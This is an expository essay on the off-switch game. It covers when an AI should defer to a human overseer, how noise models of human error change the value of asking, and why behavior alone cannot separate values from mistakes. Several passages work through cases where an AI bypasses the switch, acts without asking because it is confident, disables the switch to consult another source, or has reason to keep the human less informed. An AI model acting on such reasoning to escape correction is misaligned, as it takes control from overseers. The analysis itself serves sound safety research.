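# Which models of human noise let an AI learn what people value and judge when to defer

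## The decision to defer and what an AI must know to make it

An AI system that acts for a person usually knows only part of what she wants. It can act on its best guess, do nothing, or defer, which means letting her decide. AI safety researchers study deferring because it leaves the person in control, including of the off switch. Whether deferring serves her best depends on how much the action is worth to her and how reliably she would judge it. The AI has to infer both largely from her past choices, and people choose inconsistently and sometimes wrongly. A model of human noise is a set of assumptions about how a person's choices depart from what she values.

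*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) with a user named Alice. Her AI assistant can book her an expensive hotel but does not know how much she would like it. It treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely, where zero is the value of not booking. The average is 10, so the assistant would book if its only options were to book or not. Suppose it can also ask Alice, and she agrees exactly when the booking is good for her. She then agrees with probability 0.6, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average. When she refuses, the outcome is worth zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking without asking.

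### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general model of this decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's only objective is to maximize her utility, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and can bypass her and act, propose the action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, she either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

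| Robot's move | Human allows the action | Human presses the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the table is the shutdown baseline. U measures how much better or worse the action is than having the robot off, so a negative U means she would rather have it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a reason to treat this baseline as fixed: a shutdown command works as an emergency stop, and its utility should not depend on the robot's current task.

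The human's side of the game comes down to one function. Her approval curve, π(u), is the probability that she lets an action proceed when its true value to her is u. A perfectly rational person has a curve shaped like a step, at 0 for every negative u and at 1 from zero upward. To find what proposing is worth, the robot multiplies each possible value u by the chance that she would approve it, then averages over its belief. The benefit of override is that amount minus the value of the better alternative:

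Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive, the robot does best to propose and wait. When Δ is negative, it does better to act or shut down, whichever has the higher expected value.

Asking has value only because approval depends on U. If the human approved with some fixed probability p regardless of U, asking would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and zero. If a fair coin replaced Alice, the hotel proposal would be worth 5. This is also why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues insist that the robot should distinguish a person pressing the switch from a lightning strike that cuts the power, since only the press carries information about U.

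### Why asking a rational person never loses value

The proof splits the robot's belief into good cases, where U is positive, and bad cases, where U is negative. Let the expected gain g be the probability of a good case times the average of U in those cases, and let the expected loss l be the probability of a bad case times the average size of U in those cases. For the hotel, g = 0.6 × 30 = 18 and l = 0.4 × 20 = 8.

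1. The expected value of acting is E[U] = g − l, so the best the robot can do without asking is max(g − l, 0).
2. A rational human approves every good case and blocks every bad one. Proposing is therefore worth g.
3. The difference is Δ = g − max(g − l, 0). If g is at least as large as l, this equals l. If g is smaller, it equals g. Either way, Δ = min(g, l).
4. Neither g nor l can be negative, so neither can Δ. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad cases.

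For the hotel Δ = min(18, 8) = 8, the difference between 18 and 10. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot that would otherwise have acted gains l, the harm the human blocks, and a robot that would otherwise have shut down gains g, the good the human lets through. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive the inequality in one line. A rational human gets the larger of U and 0, and the maximum is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

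The theorem determines the sign of Δ but not its size. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90. The assistant is now 90 percent sure that Alice will like it, booking outright is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ shrinks to 0.5. If U is instead normally distributed with standard deviation σ, Δ falls from about 0.40σ when the mean is zero to 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation from zero and 0.008σ when it is two. A confident robot still gains by asking a perfect judge, but the gain is so small that minor flaws in the judge could outweigh it.

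Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a classical theorem, due to the statistician I. J. Good among others, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth shows that the comparison is inexact, because an assistant that defers to Alice must also obey her answer, and so gives up the option of booking after she refuses. That option has no value if Alice is rational, since she refuses only bad bookings. Once she can refuse by mistake, the option has value, and the assistant may want to hear her answer without being bound by it. The theorem also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that real systems will satisfy either condition.

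"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a further limit, which is that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information during play. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Two inputs and one model of noise

To calculate Δ, an AI needs the approval curve and a belief about U, measured from the shutdown baseline. It cannot get either just by asking, because the game assumes that people cannot write down their utility functions correctly, and few people could draw their own approval curves.

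Past choices can help with both, but only if the assistant assumes something about how choices relate to value. Suppose Alice once chose an airport hotel over a central one. She may value the airport hotel more, or she may have clicked the wrong button or never scrolled down to the central hotel. How much the assistant should change its belief about her values depends on how likely each explanation is. These likelihoods also affect how it should interpret her yes or no if it proposes a booking tomorrow.

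In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the human first sends the robot a set of pairwise choices. The robot infers her utility function from them and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. Each time she chooses, a normally distributed random error is added to the utility of each option, and she picks the option with the higher total. The robot uses the size of these errors both to fit her past choices and to predict whether she will press the switch.

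In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution deferred in some of them. These robots had the right noise model from the start because the game makes the form and size of the noise common knowledge, but an AI serving a real person can't be sure its model is right.

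A designer who makes the robot's belief about U very wide as a precaution makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the robot's value to its user for beliefs of different widths and found that it was highest when the width matched the uncertainty that the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but reduced its value.

### What choices can reveal

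Economists call the evidence an AI would have here stochastic choice data. These data record how often a person chooses each option from each menu, which is the set of options available to her at the time. *Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) defines them as a function that gives a probability P(A, x) for every menu A and every option x in it, with the probabilities for each menu adding up to one. If Alice takes the central hotel on 75 percent of the trips where only the central and airport hotels are available, and on 60 percent of the trips where a hostel is available too, both figures are part of her stochastic choice data. Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) is a book-length treatment of the field.

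The probabilities can describe either one person whose choices vary or a large population whose members choose differently from one another. An assistant that serves Alice needs the first interpretation, but developers who train a chatbot on the pooled judgments of many raters have data closer to the second.

The approval curve fits the same framework, since a proposal offers the human a menu of two options, "go ahead" and "shut down". But the data don't include the true value u of each action, so they give only her average approval rate, not a curve showing how that rate changes with u.

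A quantity is identified if, under the model's assumptions, only one value of it is consistent with unlimited data. For an AI that must decide whether to defer, identification has three levels.

Ordinal utility gives only the **ranking** of a person's options. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this with a cook's taste for butter in risotto. From 30 error-free comparisons between amounts of butter, the robot learns a utility curve that reproduces the cook's preferences but differs from the cook's own. It could not have done better, because any transformation of the cook's curve that keeps the amounts in the same order fits the comparisons equally well.

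**The sizes of the gaps.** Cardinal utility also measures how much better one option is than another. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 imply the same ranking as utilities of 1, 2 and 100. Analysts often try to recover the gaps from choice frequencies, assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that frequencies can badly misstate importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost the same, although much more is at stake in the medical choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that pooling people makes the problem worse, because two populations can produce identical pairwise data and still differ in the total welfare they would get from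 the same options.

An AI can know exactly how much more a person values one option than another without knowing whether either is better than shutdown. Alice's choices among hotels might show that the central one is worth 20 more to her than the airport one. If no booking is worth zero, the two hotels could be worth 30 and 10, but they could equally be worth −5 and −25, in which case she would rather have no booking at all.

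The third level is missing from much of the data developers now collect. They commonly train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers, on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that the training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the data identify the reward only up to an additive constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The scores rank answers to the same prompt, and both answers may be bad.

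The missing constant matters a great deal for the decision to defer. Each belief in the table below gives equal probability to every value in a 100-point range, and the beliefs differ only in where zero falls.

| Belief about U | Act at once | Ask a rational Alice | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
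| −90 to 10 | −40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the alternative to asking is shutting down, which is worth zero. An assistant could not learn which row it is in from choices among hotels alone. Choices from menus that include "no booking" could help, since they place the baseline on the same scale as the hotels. Benavoli and colleagues similarly put the status quo in the same set of options as the robot's proposal.

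### Knowing enough to defer

An AI does not need a full account of a person's values to decide correctly whether to defer. Its model only needs to give the right sign for Δ. An estimate of 3 does no harm when the true value is 8, because the AI defers in both cases. The unit of measurement does not matter either, because if every utility doubles and the approval curve stretches to match, Δ doubles and keeps its sign. When the sign is wrong, the person loses at least the absolute value of the true Δ, so the loss can be small if the true Δ is close to zero.

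A ranking is sometimes enough to meet the standard. If the human never errs and shutdown is among the ranked options, the AI only has to know that the action might be better or worse than shutdown. If the human can err, the AI also has to know how much better or worse. Suppose an assistant proposes to delete old files. There is a 90 percent chance that this is worth 10 to the user, and a 10 percent chance that it destroys something she needs. She misjudges one in ten good proposals and one in ten bad ones.

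If the loss has a value of −5 to her, acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and asking is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 8.05, so Δ is −0.45 and the assistant should act. If the loss has a value of −50, acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and asking is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 7.6, so Δ is 3.6 and the assistant should ask. The probabilities, her error rate and her ranking are the same in both versions, with a harmless clear-out ranked above shutdown and a harmful one below it.

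Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result, that no algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons can always select the language model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, and the other is better by 100 on a third because it corrects a critical medical error. Counting wins selects the first model, even though the second is much better on average. As in the file problem, the decision depends on an average over several cases, which can't be calculated without knowing the size of the difference in each case.

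### Four families of noise model

Economists and computer scientists have developed many models of inconsistent choice, and most of those that matter here belong to one of four families.

- Under **Luce's rule**, also called the logit model or Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses better options more often, and her costly mistakes are rarer than her cheap ones.
- In a **random utility model** she always picks her best option, but her utilities are drawn afresh from a distribution at each choice.
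- In models of **limited attention** she picks from a consideration set, the part of the menu that she notices, and may overlook something better.
- In models of **menu dependence** the relative appeal of two options changes with the other options on offer.

Each family of noise models gives a different explanation for why Alice sometimes chose the airport hotel. She may have made a mistake, wanted something different that week, or never seen the central hotel, or a third hotel on the page may have made the airport one look like a bargain. These explanations also have different implications for how she would answer a proposal. If she overlooked the central hotel, for instance, the fact that she didn't choose it is little evidence of how she would respond if an assistant suggested it.

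Choice data do not always show which account is right. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) constructs choice frequencies that a random utility model describes perfectly but that are also consistent with a model of random attention. The random attention model may fail to identify the person's preferences, even if we assume they never change.

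## How human mistakes change the value of asking

A person who sometimes misreads a proposal or presses the wrong button can still be worth asking. That depends on how often she errs, which cases she gets wrong, and how sure the AI already is. We assume for now that the AI's model of her mistakes is correct. If the model were wrong, the AI could get the sign of Δ wrong no matter how carefully it calculated.

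Her answers divide the expected gain g into a part she approves and a part she blocks, and they divide the expected loss l in the same way. If the AI would otherwise act, asking saves the harm she blocks and gives up the good she blocks:

Δ = harm blocked − good blocked, if E[U] ≥ 0

If the AI would otherwise shut down, asking gains the good she approves and costs the harm she approves:

Δ = good approved − harm approved, if E[U] < 0

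A perfect judge blocks all of l and approves all of g, which gives the earlier result Δ = min(g, l).

### Mistakes at a fixed rate

The simplest assumption is that Alice gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whatever is at stake. Neth suggests this might happen because the assistant mishears her over a noisy channel, or because she lies, deceives herself or answers strategically.

1. Alice approves a share 1 − ε of the good cases and a share ε of the bad ones, so asking is worth (1 − ε)g − εl.
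2. This equals g − ε(g + l), because each mistake either forgoes a gain or lets through a loss.
3. Subtracting the value of the better alternative, max(g − l, 0), gives Δ = min(g, l) − ε(g + l).
4. Δ is zero when ε = min(g, l)/(g + l). This is the break-even error rate.

In the first hotel example, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, g is 18 and l is 8, so the break-even rate is 8/26, or about 31 percent. If Alice gets more of her answers wrong than that, the assistant does better to book without asking. When the booking is worth between −10 and 90, g is 40.5 and l is 0.5, and the break-even rate falls to 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent, the same figure Neth gives.

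The break-even rate is highest, at 50 percent, when g and l are equal. It is then worth asking anyone who errs less than half the time. The rate approaches zero as the AI becomes more confident, which is why Neth can construct a case against deferring for any error rate above zero.

Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers the extreme case, a robot that is certain of U. The benefit of override is then

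Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = Uπ(U) if U < 0

Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if the human is sure to answer correctly. (The paper swaps the two cases, which would make Δ at least zero for every human, however unreliable, but its conclusion is still right.) The paper's example is an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

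The corollary also explains why the robot that kept a single best estimate never deferred in the 1,000 simulated games of Benavoli and colleagues. It treated its estimate as certain and modeled the person's choices as noisy, so it calculated that asking could only make the outcome worse. Benavoli and colleagues compare this robot to a neural network that outputs one number for each option. Even a rough measure of uncertainty was enough to make deferring possible. The other robots approximated the full probability distribution in three different ways, and their decisions differed little.

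If asking takes time or attention worth c, the break-even error rate drops to (min(g, l) − c)/(g + l). In the second hotel example, c = 0.5 cancels the whole benefit of asking even if Alice never errs. Benavoli and colleagues find that when sending a message lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

People may be more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other. A cautious person turns down good proposals, while a busy one approves whatever appears on her screen. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this by giving her separate chances of being right in good and bad cases. Their robot needs five numbers: the probability that U is positive or zero, the average of U in good cases, its average in bad cases, and her two chances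 of being right. If she is right with probability r₊ in good cases and r₋ in bad ones, then

value of asking = r₊g − (1 − r₋)l

and acting at once beats asking whenever (1 − r₊)g is greater than r₋l.

The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, although its proof has the correct term. For a flawless human, the printed formula therefore gives g − l, the value of acting without asking, instead of the correct value, g. The paper's condition for preferring to act is also missing a term. As printed, it requires two numbers that are never positive to have a positive sum, so no robot could meet it.

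In the second hotel example, the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If Alice approves every good booking and half of the bad ones, Δ is 0.25, and the assistant should ask. If she blocks every bad booking but also refuses 2 percent of the good ones, Δ is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, and the assistant should not ask. When an assistant is already inclined to act, asking an overseer who approves everything doesn't change the outcome, but asking one who refuses slightly too often does real harm.

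To make the game fit standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as a rational one whose utility function has its sign reversed with some probability. Benavoli and colleagues object that real people do not try to minimize their own utility. The objection does not affect the arithmetic, because a mistake between two options always means taking the worse one. The claim that the five numbers are enough for any pattern of error has a more serious problem. The calculation multiplies the human's chance of being right by the average value of the cases, which is valid only if, within the good cases and within the bad ones, her error rate does not depend on how much is at stake.

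### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the human mostly errs when it matters little. Their approval curve is the logit curve, which applies Luce's rule to the choice between going ahead and shutting down:

π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β))

The human is almost perfectly rational when the noise scale β is close to zero, and her answer approaches a coin flip as β grows.

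In the second hotel example, Δ reaches zero when β is about 6.6. At that value, Alice gets about 32 percent of her answers wrong when the booking is worth 5 or −5 to her, about 5 percent when it is worth 20, and about 0.1 percent when it is worth 45. Averaged over all the bookings the assistant considers possible, her error rate is about 8 percent, more than six times the 1.2 percent that the assistant could tolerate if her error rate did not depend on the stakes.

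This is because most of her mistakes have small consequences. She refuses about 5 percent of the good bookings, but mostly ones she would barely have enjoyed, which account for less than 1 percent of the expected gain. She approves about a third of the bad bookings, mostly the mildest, and still blocks almost three quarters of the expected loss. The expected gain she blocks and the expected loss she blocks are both about 0.36, so they cancel. Putting her two average error rates into Wängberg and colleagues' formula would give a Δ of about −1.7 instead of zero. The formula gives the right answer if r₊ is the share of the expected gain that she approves and r₋ is the share of the expected loss that she blocks.

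The table compares the average error rates at which asking stops being worthwhile. In the last row, Alice judges perfectly when the stakes are above some threshold and flips a coin when they are below it.

| Pattern of mistakes | Booking worth −40 to 60 | Booking worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any stakes | 31% | 1.2% |
| Logit | 36% | 8% |
| Coin flip when little is at stake | 40% | 10% |

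The pattern of an overseer's mistakes matters only modestly when the AI is unsure whether to act, but it matters a lot when the AI is confident. The AI therefore needs to know more than the overseer's average error rate to decide whether to defer. In the second hotel example, a 5 percent error rate would rule out asking if the overseer's mistakes were spread evenly, but not if they followed the logit curve.

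### A formula for bell-shaped beliefs

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the benefit of override has a simple form. Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where π′ is the slope of the approval curve and a correction is an answer that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, and a refusal corrects it. If μ is negative, an approval does.

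The derivation takes three steps.

1. For a normally distributed U and a smooth function π, a standard identity gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].
2. If μ is positive, the alternative to asking is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she refuses.
3. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth zero. This leaves σ²E[π′] + μE[π], which equals σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she approves.

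(The paper's proof sketch also assigns these two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is correct.)

The first term is the value of the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. It is large when the robot is uncertain and when the approval curve rises steeply through the values the robot thinks likely. If the curve slopes downward on average, so that she tends to approve worse actions more often, the first term is negative and the robot should not ask. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but without regard to U.

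For example, suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 20. The figures are rounded.

| Noise scale β | Value of her discrimination | Cost of random correction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.33 | 4.41 | −2.08 |

More noise reduces Δ in two ways. It flattens the approval curve, so her answer carries less information, and it makes her more likely to overrule a robot whose best guess is usually right.

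The break-even point in the table is exactly 20, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove why. With a normal belief and logit errors, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

For a positive μ, Δ is the average of −U(1 − π(U)). The factor 1 − π(u) equals exp(−u/2β) divided by a function symmetric around zero. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(−u/2β) keeps its shape but lowers its mean by σ²/(2β), so the sign of Δ depends only on whether the shifted mean is above or below zero. The result for negative μ follows by symmetry.

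The break-even β also depends on the shape of the belief. It is about 10.4 for a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation as the second hotel example, compared with 6.6 for the uniform belief. The normal distribution allows for bookings worse than −10, which raises the expected loss from 0.5 to about 1.1, so Alice can prevent more harm by blocking bad bookings.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that an overseer's mistakes can have different effects when she supervises two AIs. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with β = 1 can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.5, so either agent would defer if the other were switched off. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and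 the firm receives 0.4 of the first campaign's value plus 0.6 of the second's.

Suppose the second agent launches its campaign. The first agent's campaign then adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this to be about 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so its threshold falls to 0.16 and it does better to launch without asking. The second agent is in a similar position, so if neither randomizes, the only stable outcome is that both launch. If the manager never erred, neither agent would lose anything by waiting for her.

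### Gaussian noise and limited discernment

The logit curve is one of several models that make serious mistakes rare. Benavoli and colleagues use another, which adds a normally distributed error to each option's utility. If each error has standard deviation τ, the human's approval curve is Φ(u/(√2τ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both options have an error. Benavoli and colleagues' first paper includes it in the robot's payoffs but omits it from the choice probability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* corrects the omission.

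Measured from the status quo, their result is a special case of Theorem 2. Writing D for √(σ² + 2τ²) and φ for the normal density,

Δ = (σ²/D)φ(μ/D) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/D)

For the action with mean 10 and standard deviation 20, Δ reaches zero when τ is about 23.5. At that point, the human correctly judges an action worth 20 about 73 percent of the time. The logit model gives the same percentage at its break-even point, so the choice between the two curves makes little difference here.

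The other model contains no randomness. The human cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than a threshold, called her limit of discernment, and in that case she selects both. Asking therefore has two possible payoffs for the robot, one for each way of resolving the cases she could not decide, and each includes a small penalty for her indecision. A cautious robot defers only if the lower payoff is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more permissive robot defers if the higher payoff is.

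Without the penalty, the second hotel example shows how indecisive Alice can be before asking stops being worthwhile. If she cannot judge any booking worth between −d and d, for d up to 10, letting all of those bookings through causes an expected harm of d²/200, and stopping them all loses the same amount of expected good. In both cases Δ = 0.5 − d²/200, which stays positive until d reaches 10. Bookings worth between −10 and 10 make up a fifth of the possible range, so asking is worthwhile as long as the bookings she cannot judge make up less than a fifth.

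The follow-up paper connects the two models. A person whose interface forces her to choose between options she can't tell apart will sometimes pick the worse one, so her answers will look like those of someone with Gaussian noise. If the interface lets her say that she can't tell, the AI learns which of her answers it can rely on. It also learns that little is at stake in the others, at least when her indecision comes from a small difference in value. People can also err by never considering an option, but a proposal at least brings it to their attention.

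### Learning from an answer and being bound by it

An assistant that defers to Alice can no longer book once she refuses, while one that only listens to her still can. Neth compares the two assistants in a case where Alice occasionally makes mistakes.

Suppose that in the second hotel example she answers wrongly 2 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking outright. Asking her while remaining free to overrule her is worth exactly 40, because the assistant will book the hotel whether she agrees or refuses. She refuses with probability 0.116, and after a refusal there is only about a 16 percent chance that she would like the hotel. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she did not, so the booking is still worth about 2.8.

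The same reasoning applies to any approval curve. For an assistant that would otherwise act,

Δ = −Pr(refusal) × E[U | refusal]

For an assistant that would otherwise act, deferring is therefore worthwhile exactly when a refusal would make the action look bad on average, so that the assistant would then choose to stop even if it were free to continue. For an assistant that would otherwise shut down, it is worthwhile exactly when an approval would persuade the assistant to act. An assistant that defers only when Δ is positive never binds itself to an answer it expects to disagree with, so its deference is much weaker than a promise to obey.

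If mistakes are independent, the assistant can recover much of the lost value by asking again. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyzes a robot that can require a Boltzmann-rational person to confirm her choice several times before it obeys. If the hotel assistant cancels only after two refusals, Alice, with her 2 percent error rate, blocks 0.04 percent of the good bookings and still stops 96 percent of the bad ones. Δ rises from −0.32 to about 0.46 if the second question has no downside. Repetition does not help if Alice is deceiving herself, because she will give the same wrong answer twice.

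Some would reply that an AI should not always defer to someone who makes mistakes, and Neth accepts the assistant's reasoning if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the assistant calculates both g and l from those beliefs. An overconfident AI underestimates l and calculates too low a break-even error rate, so it sees the least reason to ask when it most needs correcting. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough in the plan and doubts that our answers are reliable, it goes ahead without asking.

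Neth argues that correct initial beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as a correct objective, which is the difficulty the off-switch game was meant to avoid. The mathematics supports this criticism, because the sign of Δ depends on the exact beliefs only when the judge is imperfect.

### When the human and the AI know different things

A human who reasons perfectly can still block good actions and approve bad ones if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the game in which each side sees only some of the facts. In its main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

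| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. She expects −1 from running the code on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff is 1. The AI can raise this to 7/4 if it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking.

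With legacy code, she reasons well but always answers incorrectly, blocking the outcome worth 3 and approving the one worth −1. Acting is worth 1 to the AI and asking is worth −0.5, so Δ is −1.5. With modern code, acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 2.5. An AI that looked only at her answers might conclude that she is careless, when she is only missing one fact.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is still optimal, as in the original result, when the AI has no useful information beyond what the human has. If the human has no useful information beyond what the AI has, the AI never needs to defer. When each has useful information the other lacks, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

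They show this with a second example, in which the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B. If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the AI does best to ask about both types, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole version number, it does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, for an average of 4/3. The extra information makes her a better judge of type B, which she now approves on version 1.1, where it is worth 3. But she would also approve type A on that version, where it is worth −2. The AI therefore uses its question to signal that the code is type B.

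Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is again optimal. Limited communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce how often the AI defers. If the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies about the facts, giving her more information can even make the outcome worse, so an AI could have a reason to keep her less informed.

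Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example of the damage this last kind of human can allow. A warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. A fast retrieval is worth −840 to her if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

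The operator reasons correctly about the risk as she sees it, but she fails to treat the robot's question as evidence. If they had a shared rule that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would stop the retrieval at once. Tong calculates that such a rule would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, even though the robot starts out only 50 percent sure that the operator would object to the damage. Without the rule, she would probably become suspicious only after an accident. Having the robot ask about every retrieval would not solve the problem, because she could learn nothing about the shelf from its questions.

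## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An AI can calculate the benefit of overriding Alice only if it knows how she errs, but it would have to infer her errors and her values from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavior determines both.

They describe a person as a pair. Her reward function R assigns a number to every action in every situation and represents what she values. Her planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all her reasoning, biases and slips. If B is her behavior, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then

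p(R) = B

An observer sees only a person's behavior, B. A planner and a reward function are compatible with B if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows B completely, so it would learn nothing more by watching her longer. Her approval curve is part of the planner.

### Every reward function fits every behavior

The central theorem has a very short proof.

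1. Take any behavior B and any reward function R.
2. Define a planner that produces B whatever reward function it is given.
3. This planner produces B from R, so the pair is compatible.

Since R could be anything, knowing B rules out no reward function. We know people are not like this planner, which ignores what the person wants, but we could not have learned that from B alone. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. Bayesian reasoning does not avoid the problem, because an AI must average over planners to calculate how probable B is under a given R, so it needs to know in advance how probable each planner is.

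Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments narrows down her reward function. But if her planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because it could err differently in each one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that if two possible worlds produce the same record of behavior but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is.

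The cost can be large. An AI's regret is the difference between the value it could have achieved for the person and the value it did achieve. Writing q for the AI's own policy, Armstrong and Mindermann state the bound as

max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that when an AI's reward signal may be corrupted, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs every reward function with its reverse. For example, suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the AI does not know which. If it picks the first with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) if the first is better and 2q if the second is better. The larger of these is never below 1, which is half the worst possible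 regret of 2. The AI minimizes its worst-case regret by flipping a coin. The bound does not measure how likely the worst case is.

### Three degenerate explanations

Suppose Alice always approves a booking at the airport hotel and always refuses one at the central hotel. She might enjoy the central hotel more but compare the listed prices without noticing that the central hotel's is for the whole stay and the airport hotel's is per night. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs of values and decision procedures that fit any behavior equally well.

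- The **indifferent planner** produces her behavior whatever she values. Its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing.
- The **greedy planner** takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she never errs.
- The **anti-greedy planner** takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she always errs.

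A booking's value, measured from the shutdown baseline, is the reward for approving it minus the reward for refusing it. The values in the first row are illustrative.

| Explanation | Airport hotel | Central hotel | Was refusing the central hotel a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misreads prices | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |
| Greedy planner | 1 | −1 | No |
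| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1 | 1 | Yes |

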